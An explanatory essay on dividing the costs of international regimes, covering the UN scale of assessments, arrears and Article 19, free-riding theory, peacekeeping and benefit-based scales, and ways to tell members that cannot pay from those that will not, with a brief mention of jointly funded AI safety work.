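# Sharing the costs of international regimes when members differ in willingness and ability to pay

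## What members share the cost of, and why some do not pay

In international relations, a regime is a set of rules and bodies that several states maintain together by treaty or looser agreement. These bodies include treaty inspectorates, scientific panels, aid funds and courts. Every regime costs money, and its members have to divide the bill even though they differ greatly in how much they can pay and how much they care about the result. Governments and companies that wanted to jointly fund AI safety work, such as model testing or shared scientific assessments, would face the same problem.

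The most familiar bill of this kind is the regular budget of the United Nations (UN), which is separate from its peacekeeping budget. The General Assembly, where all 193 members sit, divides the regular budget among them. The 2026 total was $3.45 billion, and the smallest bills, sent to states such as Tuvalu and Burundi, were $31,790. Payment was due on 8 February, and 143 members had paid in full by 1 October (United Nations, 2026).

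São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off central Africa, is missing from that list. It had already fallen so far behind on its payments that it stood to lose its vote in the Assembly. The United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* reports that a committee of experts recommended in June 2025 that São Tomé and Bolivia keep their votes for the coming session. The Assembly agreed that October in the resolution *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2025), finding that conditions beyond their control had stopped them from paying.

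The United States is also missing from the list. Its bill for 2026 was $767 million, according to an unnamed UN official in The Independent's *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says* (2026), and it had paid nothing in 2025. In September 2026 it sent $725 million but still owed $1.31 billion, Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reported. Nobody attributes this to an inability to pay. At a meeting of the Assembly's budget committee in May, the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, complained that one member was not paying "despite having the capacity to pay", according to the United Nations' summary, *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* (2026).

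### Dues, gifts and a member's own costs

Both states owe assessed contributions, which are payments required of every member and set by an agreed formula. After the Assembly approves a budget, UN staff calculate each member's amount, based broadly on national income, with a minimum of 0.001 per cent of the total and a maximum of 22 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that a state accepts the legal obligation to pay when it joins. Donors choose whether to make voluntary contributions and may stop at any time. The UN children's fund and the World Food Programme rely on these contributions, which donors can reserve for particular projects. A contribution of staff, equipment or services instead of money is called an in-kind contribution.

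A member that does not pay its assessment still owes the money, unlike a donor that stops making voluntary contributions. Arrears are assessed contributions from earlier periods that are still unpaid. Strictly, then, a member that pays late but within the year is not in arrears. China, for example, paid its $641 million on 1 September 2026, almost seven months after the due date, and carries no debt for that bill into 2027. Officials and journalists often use "arrears" for everything outstanding, which is one reason published totals disagree.

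Members also bear costs that never pass through the organisation's accounts. Suppose a treaty obliges each member to license its laboratories. The members share the cost of the treaty's secretariat, but each hires its own licensing officers. A state's incremental cost is the part of that spending it would not have taken on without the treaty. For a poor state, this cost can easily exceed its dues, and a formula that cuts those dues to almost nothing does not reduce it.

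NATO had both shared and individual costs in the 1960s. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) describes how the allies divided the cost of common supply depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages, while each ally paid for its own troops. The allies' shares of these two costs were very different. Individual members can also end up bearing a shared cost. UN peacekeeping relies on governments that send soldiers and equipment and expect reimbursement, and by May 2026 the UN was about $483 million behind on reimbursements for equipment alone. Many of those governments are poor, and the Group of 77 said they were in effect financing the missions themselves because other members had not paid their dues.

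### Why a small state gains by paying nothing

Much of what a regime produces benefits its members whether or not they have paid. A state that stopped contributing to an inspectorate, for example, would still benefit from the safety the inspections provide. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and free-riding means enjoying it while leaving others to pay.

Olson and Zeckhauser worked out what this implies for states by imagining two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which differ in how much they value their common defence. They used curves, but the same point can be made with invented numbers. In this example, both states want inspection teams, each costing $10 million, and each additional team is worth less than the one before.

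| Team | Worth to Big Atlantis ($ million) | Worth to Little Atlantis ($ million) | Worth to both ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| 2nd | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 3rd | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| 4th | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 5th | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 6th | 5 | 2 | 7 |

At $10 million a team, Big Atlantis would hire four teams on its own, because the fourth is worth $12 million to it and the fifth only $8 million. Little Atlantis would hire one on its own. When the two act together, Big's four teams already give Little $30 million in benefits, and a fifth would bring it only $3 million. If Little paid for one of the four out of a sense of obligation, Big would hire only three, because it wants four in total, and Little would have spent $10 million without getting any more inspection. So Little pays nothing and receives about a quarter of the total benefit, even if it is neither greedy nor hostile.

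A second, less obvious loss is that neither state will hire the fifth team, although it costs $10 million and is worth $11 million to the two together. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, this shortfall arises because each state weighs only its own benefit. It remains even if the burden evens out, as it may in an all-out war, when a state does not cut its own effort in response to an ally's contribution to the common force.

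Big Atlantis could threaten to stop paying unless Little contributes. Olson and Zeckhauser doubt that such threats work, because the large state would hurt itself badly by carrying one out and could gain only the small state's modest contribution.

Their remedy is to share the cost of each additional unit in fixed percentages, as assessed contributions do. If Big pays 75 per cent of every team and Little 25 per cent, a team costs Big $7.5 million and Little $2.5 million, and both now want exactly five. But Little's net gain is $20.5 million under the formula and $30 million as a free-rider, so the incentive to free-ride remains. Little has a reason to oppose the formula or, if it cannot, to accept it and then not pay. If Big instead goes on funding the first four teams and the two split only the fifth, both are slightly better off than when Little pays nothing.

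### How the theory has fared

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their argument with rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Among 14 NATO members in 1964, the correlation between the size of an ally's economy and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Among 97 UN members in 1961, larger economies also did better at meeting or exceeding their normal assessments, with a correlation of 0.40. The tendency is real but loose, and most of the variation between members has other causes. The results for foreign aid were mixed and inconclusive.

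The depots and pipelines are the most persuasive evidence. The allies did share each additional cost by percentage for these, and the pattern reversed, with the smaller allies paying a larger share of their national income than the big ones (a correlation of −0.54). General American generosity could not explain both results. Olson and Zeckhauser admit, however, that the depots were in continental Europe and eventually became the host countries' property, so some small allies were partly buying something for themselves.

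Sandler (1993), in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*, surveyed 25 years of research and compared two models. In the original model, whatever an ally buys benefits every ally equally. In the "joint product" model, the same spending also brings the buyer a private benefit, and the larger that benefit is, the less reason there is to expect small members to contribute too little. Portugal had already hinted at this. In 1964 it was one of the poorest allies but spent 7.7 per cent of its national product on defence, second only to the United States, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. This is fairly encouraging for anyone designing a regime, since members have a reason to contribute when doing so also benefits them individually.

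Ellmers (2026), in *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026*, counts 42 UN members that did not pay their 2025 assessments in full. Most were small countries, as the theory predicts, but the United States, the largest member, owed about 95 per cent of the unpaid money. The model's definition of size partly explains this discrepancy. A "large" state is one that places a high value on the common work, and economic size is only a proxy for that value. A rich state whose government thinks the work worthless or harmful therefore has the same incentives as Little Atlantis. When the state in Big Atlantis's position changes its mind, no other member has a comparably large assessment that could make up for the missing payment.

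### Five kinds of non-payer

Free-riding explains only some unpaid bills. It helps to separate five situations, because each calls for a different response.

Some members cannot pay because their governments lack the money and will probably still lack it next year. The Assembly treated Bolivia and São Tomé as unable to pay when it let them keep their votes.

Other members are temporarily short of cash. They expect to have the money, but not by the due date, perhaps because their budget year starts at a different time or because they are waiting for a loan. Lesotho paid its $31,790 on 16 September 2026, about two weeks after China paid. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether either country was short of cash.

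An unwilling member can pay but chooses not to, which is called withholding. It may be free-riding, or it may want to punish the organisation or extract reforms from it. The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (January 2026) reported that the Trump administration "has refused to pay at all", whereas earlier Republican administrations had held back part of the dues. Ellmers notes that Congress approved UN funding and the president signed the bill on 3 February. The large payment came about seven months later.

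A fourth group disputes whether it owes the money, or how much it owes. The UN assesses the United States at 26.15 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, but a 1994 US law caps the country's payments at 25 per cent. On a budget of $5.4 billion, the gap adds about $62 million a year to the disputed debt. Leaving an organisation can also lead to a dispute over what a member owes. The United States has quit the World Health Organization, whose legal advisers maintain that it still owes its dues for 2024 and 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *What happens if the UN goes bankrupt?* (2026). A member may dispute a debt because it is unwilling to pay, but a penalty is unlikely to end the dispute while the two sides disagree about the amount.

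Finally, a member may have the money and want to pay but be unable to transfer it, for instance because financial sanctions make banks refuse the payment. Such cases are hard to recognise from outside. Venezuela owed the UN $38 million in January 2026 and had lost its vote. Its economy was in serious trouble, but the accounts would show the same debt if the government had chosen not to pay or if no bank would transfer the money.

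The five labels are better applied to individual debts than to whole countries, because a country can owe money for several reasons at once. The Congressional Research Service, for example, attributes American arrears to mismatched budget years, delayed payments, deliberate withholding and the peacekeeping cap.

An organisation that treated all these members the same way would do badly, whichever treatment it chose. If it forgave everyone who fell behind, assessed contributions would in effect be voluntary, and Little Atlantis would again have every reason to pay nothing. States that had been paying would object. The European Union's delegate told the budget committee in May that the burden could not keep falling on the members that meet their obligations.

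If the regime instead took the vote from every member that failed to pay, without exceptions, a government that could not find $31,790 would still be unable to pay and would have less reason to stay. Its departure would barely affect the budget, since the American bill is about 24,000 times as large. But the regime would lose a member, and an inspectorate could lose access to that country.

The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to treat members that cannot pay differently from those that will not. Under Article 19, a member loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears reach the amount of its contributions for the previous two full years, but the Assembly may let it vote if conditions beyond its control caused the failure to pay. This exception is hard to apply because a government knows its own finances far better than the other members do, and one that would rather not pay has an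 incentive to say that it cannot.

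## How each member's share is set

The UN divides its regular budget using a formula that estimates each member's capacity to pay. The resulting table, called the scale of assessments, lists each member's percentage of the budget. The General Assembly adopts a new scale every three years, and the current one runs from 2025 to 2027.

The Committee on Contributions, an 18-member expert body, prepares the UN scale of assessments and has used the same method since the 2001–2003 scale. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) sets out the calculation, which has many simple steps.

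### From national income to a percentage

Each member's share is based first on its gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad. UN statisticians convert each year's figure into dollars, normally at the market exchange rate. They then run the whole calculation twice, once with average GNI over three years (2020–2022 for the present scale) and once with the average over six (2017–2022), and take the midpoint of the two results. The Assembly adopted this method in 2000 as a compromise between members that wanted a short period, which tracks a country's current income, and members that wanted a long one, which keeps bills stable.

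The statisticians then deduct a notional repayment of foreign debt:

*debt-adjusted income = average GNI − 12.5% of average external debt*

The 12.5 per cent reflects an assumption that countries repay their debts over eight years. Only countries below the World Bank's line for high-income economies get this deduction.

The next step, the low per capita income adjustment, makes a much bigger difference. It compares a country's debt-adjusted income per head with a threshold, which is the average income per head of the whole membership ($11,473 in the six-year calculation). A country below the threshold has its share cut:

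*reduction = 80% × (1 − income per head ÷ threshold)*

The 80 per cent is called the gradient. It was 40 per cent in 1948 and 85 per cent in 1983. The Assembly included the present figure in its resolution on the 2025–2027 scale.

| Income per head as a share of the threshold | Reduction | Part of debt-adjusted income that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 28% |
| 25% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
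| 75% | 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The relief shrinks quickly as a country's income per head rises. If income per head doubles from a quarter of the threshold to half, the proportion of the country's income that counts rises from 40 to 60 per cent, so the income on which it pays triples.

The last step applies three limits: a minimum of 0.001 per cent (the floor), a maximum of 22 per cent (the ceiling), and a cap of 0.010 per cent for countries on the UN's list of least developed countries.

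An invented country of 20 million people has a GNI of $62.5 billion and external debt of $20 billion. Deducting $2.5 billion for debt leaves $60 billion, or $3,000 per person. If the threshold is $12,000, the country's income per person is a quarter of the threshold, and 40 per cent of its debt-adjusted income, or $24 billion, counts. If the debt-adjusted income of all members comes to $90 trillion, the country's share falls from 0.067 per cent to 0.027 per cent, then rises to about 0.028 per cent because it helps cover the reductions that the two upper limits give to others. In 2026 each thousandth of a per cent cost $31,790, so the country would pay about $890,000, compared with $2.1 million if all of its debt-adjusted income counted. If it were on the list of least developed countries, it would pay $317,900.

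### Who makes up the difference

The shares must add up to 100 per cent, so when one member's share is reduced, others must pay more. The Committee's June 2024 calculation, based on 2017–2022 income data, shows how many percentage points each step moved.

| Step | Points moved | Who pays less | Who pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt adjustment | 0.766 | 121 indebted members | The rest, because all shares are recalculated |
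| Low per capita income adjustment | 7.897 | 130 members below the threshold | Members above the threshold, except the United States |
| Cap for least developed countries | 0.219 | 8 of the 45 countries on the list | All others, except members at the floor and the United States |
| 22 per cent ceiling | 3.283 | The United States | All others, except members at the floor or the least developed countries' cap |

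The floor, by contrast, makes 14 very small economies pay slightly more than the formula would require, which saves the other members very little.

The last row of the table means that poor countries help pay for the American ceiling. Spreading 3.283 points over the other members raises their shares by about 4.4 per cent, or roughly $37,000 a year for the invented country.

Members above the threshold pay for most of the relief to poorer ones. In the six-year calculation, this raised their shares by a uniform 13.6 per cent. A country that crosses the threshold therefore loses its discount and takes on a surcharge in the same year. One that moves from 95 per cent of the threshold to just above it goes from a 4 per cent discount to a 13.6 per cent surcharge, so its rate on each dollar of income rises by about 18 per cent. Until 1979 all members shared the cost of the relief, which made the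 jump smaller, but some countries slightly below the threshold paid more in surcharge than they received in discount.

When a large economy crosses the threshold, the other members' payments can also change. Between the 2022–2024 scale and the June 2024 calculation, the number of members receiving the discount fell only from 131 to 130, but their combined share of income dropped from 35.7 to 17.4 per cent. A very large economy, presumably China's, must have left the group. On the earlier scale, most members above the threshold paid about 30 per cent more than their share of world income. With China sharing the cost of the discount, that premium should be smaller.

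### A ceiling that members bargained over

The ceiling is the first step in the calculation that in effect takes account of a government's willingness to pay, because it limits what the largest economy owes to a figure its government was prepared to accept. The United States had about 25.3 per cent of members' debt-adjusted income in the June 2024 calculation. The ceiling removed 3.3 percentage points, worth about $104 million at 2026 rates. The real benefit is larger, because the United States also contributes nothing to the relief for poorer members. If it had paid a proportional part of that relief, its share would have been about 27.7 per cent.

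The ceiling stood above 31 per cent in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Assembly lowered it to 25 per cent for the 1974–1976 scale and to 22 per cent from 2001. As the Group of 77 (2025) told the Assembly's budget committee, members agreed to the last cut in 2000 to get arrears paid, and most of those arrears were American. The Group calls the ceiling a "political compromise" that contradicts capacity to pay, and wants the Assembly to review it.

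The United States is still the largest debtor, so the cut has not led it to pay promptly. Nobody knows whether its debt would be larger if the ceiling were still 25 per cent. It might be, because if the largest payer is assessed more than it will accept, the excess may go unpaid and add to its debt, as has happened with the disputed part of the American peacekeeping bill.

There is also a case for lowering the ceiling further. Ellmers points out that a scale based on national income leaves the regular budget dependent on two countries, the United States at 22 per cent and China at 20. CoNGO's *Responding to the United Nations Financial Emergency*, a resolution from a conference of non-governmental organisations, calls for members to cut the ceiling significantly, without raising the bills of countries in poverty, so that one government's withholding does less damage. Each percentage point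 taken off the American share would make the budget more secure but cost the other members about $32 million a year, and the saving would go to the state whose non-payment made the budget insecure.

### Peacekeeping and responsibility

Peacekeeping has a separate scale, which raises some members' regular rates and lowers others'. The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024) gives the rates for 2025–2027. Most rich countries pay their regular rate. A few, including Singapore and Qatar, get a 7.5 per cent discount. The discounts rise through several levels to 80 per cent for countries such as India and Brazil and 90 per cent for the least developed countries.

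The five permanent members of the Security Council cover all these discounts. They pay 61.7 per cent of peacekeeping costs in 2026, compared with 51.9 per cent of the regular budget, and each pays about 19 per cent above its regular rate. China's rate, for example, rises from 20.004 to 23.766 per cent. The United Nations (2026) billed China $9.05 million, before credits, for the UN force on the Golan Heights for January to June 2026. At its regular rate, China's bill would have been about $7.6 million.

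This surcharge does not depend on income per head, so China pays it at the same rate as the United States. The argument for it is that the five permanent members bear responsibility for the missions, because the Security Council authorises them and any of the five can veto one.

The peacekeeping scale also reflects members' willingness to pay. When the Assembly adopted it, members agreed that the Bahamas, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, which would otherwise pay the full rate, should get a 7.5 per cent discount for these three years only, at the permanent members' expense. Bulgaria and Romania volunteered to pay 30 per cent of their regular rates, although they could have paid 20.

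The peacekeeping scale is also better than the regular one at phasing out a discount. Czechia is moving up to the full rate in three annual steps, from 0.252 per cent in 2025 to 0.344 per cent in 2027.

### Charging by benefit

Some organisations charge members according to how much each uses or gains from the organisation's work. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) cites the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which makes rules for shipping and divides its budget by the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which divides its budget by each member's share of international trade. Curl argues that governments dislike recurring bills they do not control, and will accept them more readily if those that benefit most also pay most.

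The theory from the 1960s supports him. The 75–25 split led Big and Little Atlantis to want the same number of inspection teams because the fifth team's value to each was in roughly the same ratio. A split by national income would have this effect only if the richer state also valued inspection more, by about the same proportion as its income was higher.

Benefit-based scales are difficult to set because benefits are hard to measure. Anyone can look up a fleet's tonnage, but there is no comparable figure for how much safety a country gets from an inspectorate, and a government asked to report its own benefit would understate it. Members may also try to change whatever the organisation measures. Curl raises this problem for a research body that charged by the number of researchers from each country, and says it would need to cap contributions and hire on merit. Benefit-based scales can also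 be hard on poor countries, because a poor state with a large shipping registry may owe more than a rich one with few ships.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, lets each member state choose its own class of contribution from a list. This avoids arguments about capacity to pay, but it is also the method most exposed to free-riding. Little Atlantis would pick the lowest class. Curl reports that 20.9 per cent of the ITU's 2024 budget came from sources other than members' dues, such as publication sales and fees for radio filings, which charge users directly.

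### Relief from one part of the bill

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has combined capacity to pay with special treatment for one programme. Under its statute, members must follow the UN's principles when they set their scale, according to *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide from VCDNP, a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna. The IAEA takes its base rates from the UN scale and adjusts them because the two organisations have different members.

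Poorer members received partial relief, known as shielding, from the cost of safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks that verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards became the agency's largest programme in the late 1970s as a result of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A poor country without reactors has little for inspectors to visit, and its government may have joined mainly for help with nuclear medicine or agriculture. Shielding lowers its bill for the work it is likely to value least, so the arrangement takes account of willingness to pay as well as poverty. The objection is that inspections elsewhere protect that country too. If it does not pay for them, other members have to, even though the base rate already allows for its low income.

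Removing shielding has taken a long time. Members began phasing it out for some states in 2008, under a resolution of the 2003 General Conference, and the scale the agency proposed in 2025 still had to take the phase-out into account.

### The dispute over the formula

The Group of 77 defends capacity to pay as the fundamental criterion for sharing UN costs and says that developing countries' combined share has risen substantially since 2000 while developed countries' share has fallen. According to a UN summary of a 2024 debate, one speaker said that the share of the Group and China for 2025–2027 was four times what it had been 15 years earlier. China's share alone is 20 per cent. The Group also argues from responsibility, objecting that the only member to benefit from the ceiling also has special privileges in the Security Council.

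Richer members complain that the adjustments have pushed their assessments too far above their share of world income. In an earlier debate that IISD reported, South Korea said the gap should stay within a reasonable range. Japan, which now pays 6.93 per cent, said it had accepted a share of more than 20 per cent because the figure reflected economic realities at the time.

Both sides invoke capacity to pay, so they mostly argue about how to measure it. Some members of the Committee on Contributions think the low-income discount goes to too many countries. They noted in 2024 that 106 of the 133 countries receiving it in the six-year calculation were middle-income, and that 51 upper-middle-income countries got 32.4 per cent of the relief. If the threshold were lowered to the World Bank's line for low-income countries, $1,053 per person, the discount would shift only 0.131 points instead of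 8.537.

Even a less drastic version would hurt countries that its supporters mean to help. If the threshold were $4,125, the upper limit for lower-middle-income countries, the invented country, with an income of $3,000 a head, would still qualify for a reduction. But the reduction would be much smaller because the country's income per head would be closer to the threshold. About 78 per cent of its income would count instead of 40 per cent, so its bill would almost double.

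The debt adjustment is based on countries repaying external debt over eight years. They took about 9.5 years on average in 2017–2022, which would justify deducting about 10.5 per cent of the debt each year. Some Committee members would rather deduct actual repayments, or count only public debt. Others reply that if only actual repayments were deducted, a country too poor to make them would lose the relief, although it may need it most.

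The Committee has also considered a "safeguard" that would cap each member's assessment at, say, 20 per cent above its share of world income. Opponents object that this would undo part of the low-income adjustment. To remove the sudden jump in assessments at the low-income threshold, the Committee could again spread the cost of the relief over all members, or recalculate everyone's shares after reducing poor countries' incomes, as it does for debt.

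None of these proposals had won agreement by the Committee's June 2025 session. According to the United Nations, the Committee decided to study the safeguard, the jump at the threshold and the scope of any reform further, and to review all elements of the method again in June 2026. It rejected a return to the "scheme of limits", which restricted how far a member's rate could move between the scales of 1986 to 1998 and created distortions of its own. The Assembly makes the final decisions, and the Group of 77 calls almost every element of the formula non-negotiable except the 22 per cent ceiling. Since each change would raise some members' shares and lower others', the members that would pay more have reason to defend the existing method.

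Another proposal is to recalculate the scale every year so that it reflects more recent data. Bills for 2027 will rest on incomes from no later than 2022, so a country that suffered a war or a disaster in 2023 will be billed as if it had not happened. The Assembly can grant an exemption that protects the country's vote, but this does not reduce its bill. Critics say annual recalculation would make national budgeting harder and require the Assembly to approve a scale every year. Newer figures would also be less reliable. By June 2024, only 104 members had submitted national accounts for 2022 directly to the UN, and its statisticians had to estimate the national income of 36.

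## Telling a member that cannot pay from one that will not

A government that asks other members to excuse its debt knows how much money it could raise and whether it would pay if it had the money. The other members know neither, but they can at least use published accounts to estimate how much it could raise. They have much less evidence of whether it would pay, because a government that never intends to pay behaves, for a while, just like one that intends to pay later.

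An organisation can investigate a member's claim that it cannot pay. It can also offer every member the same set of options and learn from what each one chooses. Economists call this second method screening.

### Letting members sort themselves

Suppose a rich state and a poor one each owe dues of 10. A unit of cash today costs the rich state 1.02, roughly what it would repay on a short loan. The poor state is waiting for tax revenue, and a unit today costs it 1.5 because it would have to borrow on harsh terms or leave salaries unpaid. It expects a unit next year to cost only 1.1. The organisation knows none of this. It lets each state either pay 10 now or defer for a year at 5 per cent interest and pay 10.5.

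Paying now costs the rich state 10.2. Deferring would cost it at least 10.5, assuming that a unit of cash next year costs it at least 1, so it pays now. Paying now would cost the poor state 15, while deferring costs it 11.55 (10.5 × 1.1), so it defers. The organisation learns from these choices which state was short of cash, without inspecting either state's finances.

The scheme depends on charging interest. If deferral were free, the rich state would defer too, because paying 10 next year is cheaper than paying 10.2 today. With these numbers, any rate above 2 per cent and below about 36 per cent leads the rich state to pay now and the other to defer, so the organisation can set a rate that separates them even if its estimates of their finances are quite wrong.

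Two other kinds of member spoil the result.

| Member | Cost of paying now | Cost of deferring | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 10.2 | 10.5 or more | Pays now |
| Short of cash this year | 15 | 11.55 | Defers |
| Short of cash every year | 15 | 15.75 | Pays at great cost or falls behind |
| Able to pay but never means to | 10.2 | 0 | Defers |

If cash will still cost a state 1.5 next year, waiting only adds interest. Forgiveness would help that state, but offering it would not distinguish members that cannot pay from those that will not, since all of them would rather owe nothing.

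The state that never intends to pay is a worse problem. Deferral costs it nothing, and when it signs, it looks exactly like the state that is waiting for tax revenue. The organisation can tell them apart only when the money is due and does not arrive. It can bring that moment forward by asking for part of the debt at signing. If the plan requires 2 now, the cash-short state bears a cost of 3 today and 9.24 next year, which is still less than 15, while the state that never intends to pay must hand over 2 to get its delay. A broken plan does not prove bad faith, though, because a poor state whose taxes fall short a second time will also break its plan.

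### How often a direct test goes wrong

For members that only a waiver can help, the organisation has to judge whether the plea is true, and it will accept some false pleas and reject some true ones. Suppose it receives 100 pleas of inability, of which 70 are true, and its committee accepts 90 per cent of the true pleas and 30 per cent of the false ones. It then grants 72 waivers, of which 63 go to states that could not pay and 9 (12.5 per cent) to states that could. Of the 28 pleas it rejects, 7 (25 per cent) were true.

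These figures depend on the share of pleas that are true and on the committee's strictness, as well as on its skill. If easy waivers attract more claimants, until only 40 pleas in 100 are true, the same committee grants 54 waivers, 18 of them to states that could pay. It could become stricter and accept, say, 70 per cent of true pleas and 10 per cent of false ones. On the original 100 pleas, it would then grant 52 waivers, only 3 of them to states that could pay, but 21 of its 48 refusals would fall on states that could not.

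Nobody can calculate how often the UN misjudges pleas of inability to pay, because nobody learns for certain which were true, but we can compare the harm each kind of mistake does. An exemption under Article 19 protects only the vote, so wrongly excusing one of the smallest members does very little direct harm, whereas wrongly refusing one denies a vote to a state that could not have paid. That seems to me a good argument for leniency towards the smallest members.

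The argument weakens as the bill grows, because the money matters more and other members are more likely to notice who got away with not paying.

### Excusable default

Banks that lend to governments face a similar problem, and they can seldom take a government to court and collect. Grossman and Van Huyck (1988), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, suggested that lenders and governments manage through a shared understanding of when non-payment is acceptable. The debt is then a contingent claim, meaning that the amount due depends on how the country fares. When things go badly enough, and lenders can verify it, they treat a missed payment as "excusable default" and do not punish it. Any other failure to pay is repudiation, and the government loses its reputation. Grossman and Van Huyck derived an equilibrium in which the government always pays what it owes under this understanding,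 because it values its reputation more than the money.

A lender can charge in advance for excusing a missed payment. Suppose a lender needs 10 a year on average and the borrower suffers a disaster one year in five. The lender can ask for 12.5 in each of the four good years and nothing in the bad one, and still collect 50 over the five years. The extra 2.5 a year is in effect an insurance premium. Dues include no such premium, so a regime that charges 10 a year and forgives the payment in the bad year collects only 40. Either the other members make up the difference or the regime does less work.

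The arrangement also depends on both sides being able to see that bad times have come, as they can after an earthquake or a collapse in the price of a country's main export. A finance minister's word that the treasury is empty is not enough. The exception in Article 19 is a rule of this kind, and the General Assembly verifies the claim. A regime could also list the excusing events beforehand, such as a hurricane above a certain strength or a fall in exports of more than a certain percentage, so that no government had to argue its case. Such a list would miss disasters its drafters had not foreseen, and it would excuse some governments that could still have paid.

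Economists disagree about whether reputation is enough to make governments pay. Cole and Kehoe describe the standard argument as being that bankers will be less willing to lend to a government that has defaulted. Bulow and Rogoff challenged this argument, and Cole and Kehoe responded with a more general model in which reputation can support large debts. The standard argument doesn't fit dues well, because a member that skips them is not usually hoping for a loan from the organisation. Concern for its reputation would give such a member a reason to pay only if skipping dues harmed its other dealings.

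### Is non-payment mostly incapacity?

An organisation's error rate in judging pleas of inability to pay depends heavily on the share that are true, so it matters how much good faith the organisation should presume. Treaty scholars have argued about this since the 1990s, mostly over obligations other than dues.

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments rarely break treaties on purpose. More often the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. They treat these three circumstances as legal defences, so there is no violation if the other parties accept the plea. Their clearest example of incapacity comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It requires members to report how much they consume each year of CFCs, which are gases that destroy ozone. Four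 years after governments signed the treaty, only about half of the members had fully complied with this requirement. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help.

Chayes and Chayes also give reasons to expect that states will normally comply. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and once a rule is in force officials follow it out of routine, since weighing its advantages and disadvantages again every year would take a lot of work. Only an official who wants to break the rule has to persuade colleagues. But Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can measure how far states comply in general. Their background assumption is that states tend to comply, and they adopt it because it is useful for improving treaties, so it cannot also serve as evidence of how many pleas of inability to pay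 are honest.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with their treaties but disputed what follows from this. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals chose easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and if they mostly sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway, high compliance does not show how they would behave under a demanding treaty.

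Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as the gap between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it. In their model, two states with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, and so does the punishment needed to deter cheating. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

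They also looked at violations that incapacity could not explain. Japan built the cruiser *Atago* 20 per cent heavier than it had announced under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars. The European Community subsidised oilseed producers and the United States restricted sugar imports, contrary to the trade rules of the time, because domestic interest groups wanted protection. In fisheries, many of the main violators were rich countries that could have afforded to monitor catches.

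A defender of Chayes and Chayes can reply that these cases are hand-picked, and Downs and colleagues say they chose them as counterexamples, not as typical violations. Chayes and Chayes never denied that states sometimes break their word deliberately. Both sides cite the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues count it as shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before governments ratified it, while Chayes and Chayes point to the members that could not fill in the forms. Both can be right, since a government may be willing to make a cut that it cannot measure.

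The capacity defence is weaker for dues than for most treaty duties. Chayes and Chayes observe that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, whereas limiting pollution takes scientists, inspectors and a working bureaucracy. Paying dues takes money but little administration, so incapacity is a more likely explanation when a poor member fails to license its laboratories than when it fails to pay its bill. The warning about easy pieces also applies to dues. Most UN members paid in full for 2025, but that is weak evidence that they would pay bills twice as large.

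Many of the small UN members that fell short in 2025 may well have been unable to pay, but the United States owed nearly all of the money. The UN can therefore presume good faith in most pleas of inability to pay and still regard most of the missing money as withheld.

### Evidence from payment dates, other creditors and reserves

The dates on which members pay are one source of evidence that is easy to obtain, because an organisation already records them. *UN liquidity crisis*, an analysis by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) last updated in May 2026, sorts UN members by when their full regular-budget payments have arrived since 2019.

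| Usual pattern | Some of the members |
|---|---|
| Always within the 30 days allowed | India, Ukraine, Norway, Switzerland |
| Mostly within the 30 days | Nepal, Kiribati, Germany, Australia |
| Often very late, by the end of September | Haiti, Mozambique, Saudi Arabia, Oman |
| Often unpaid at the end of the year | Chad, Yemen, Brazil, Israel |
| Always unpaid at the end of the year | Afghanistan, South Sudan, Argentina, United States |

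Both rich and poor states are among the earliest and the latest payers. Ukraine has paid on time throughout a full-scale war, so a war does not by itself prove that a government cannot pay. Saudi Arabia often pays very late, which poverty cannot explain. However, the dates record only when a member finished paying, so Mexico, which still owed about half of its 2025 bill at the end of that year, is grouped with members that had paid nothing.

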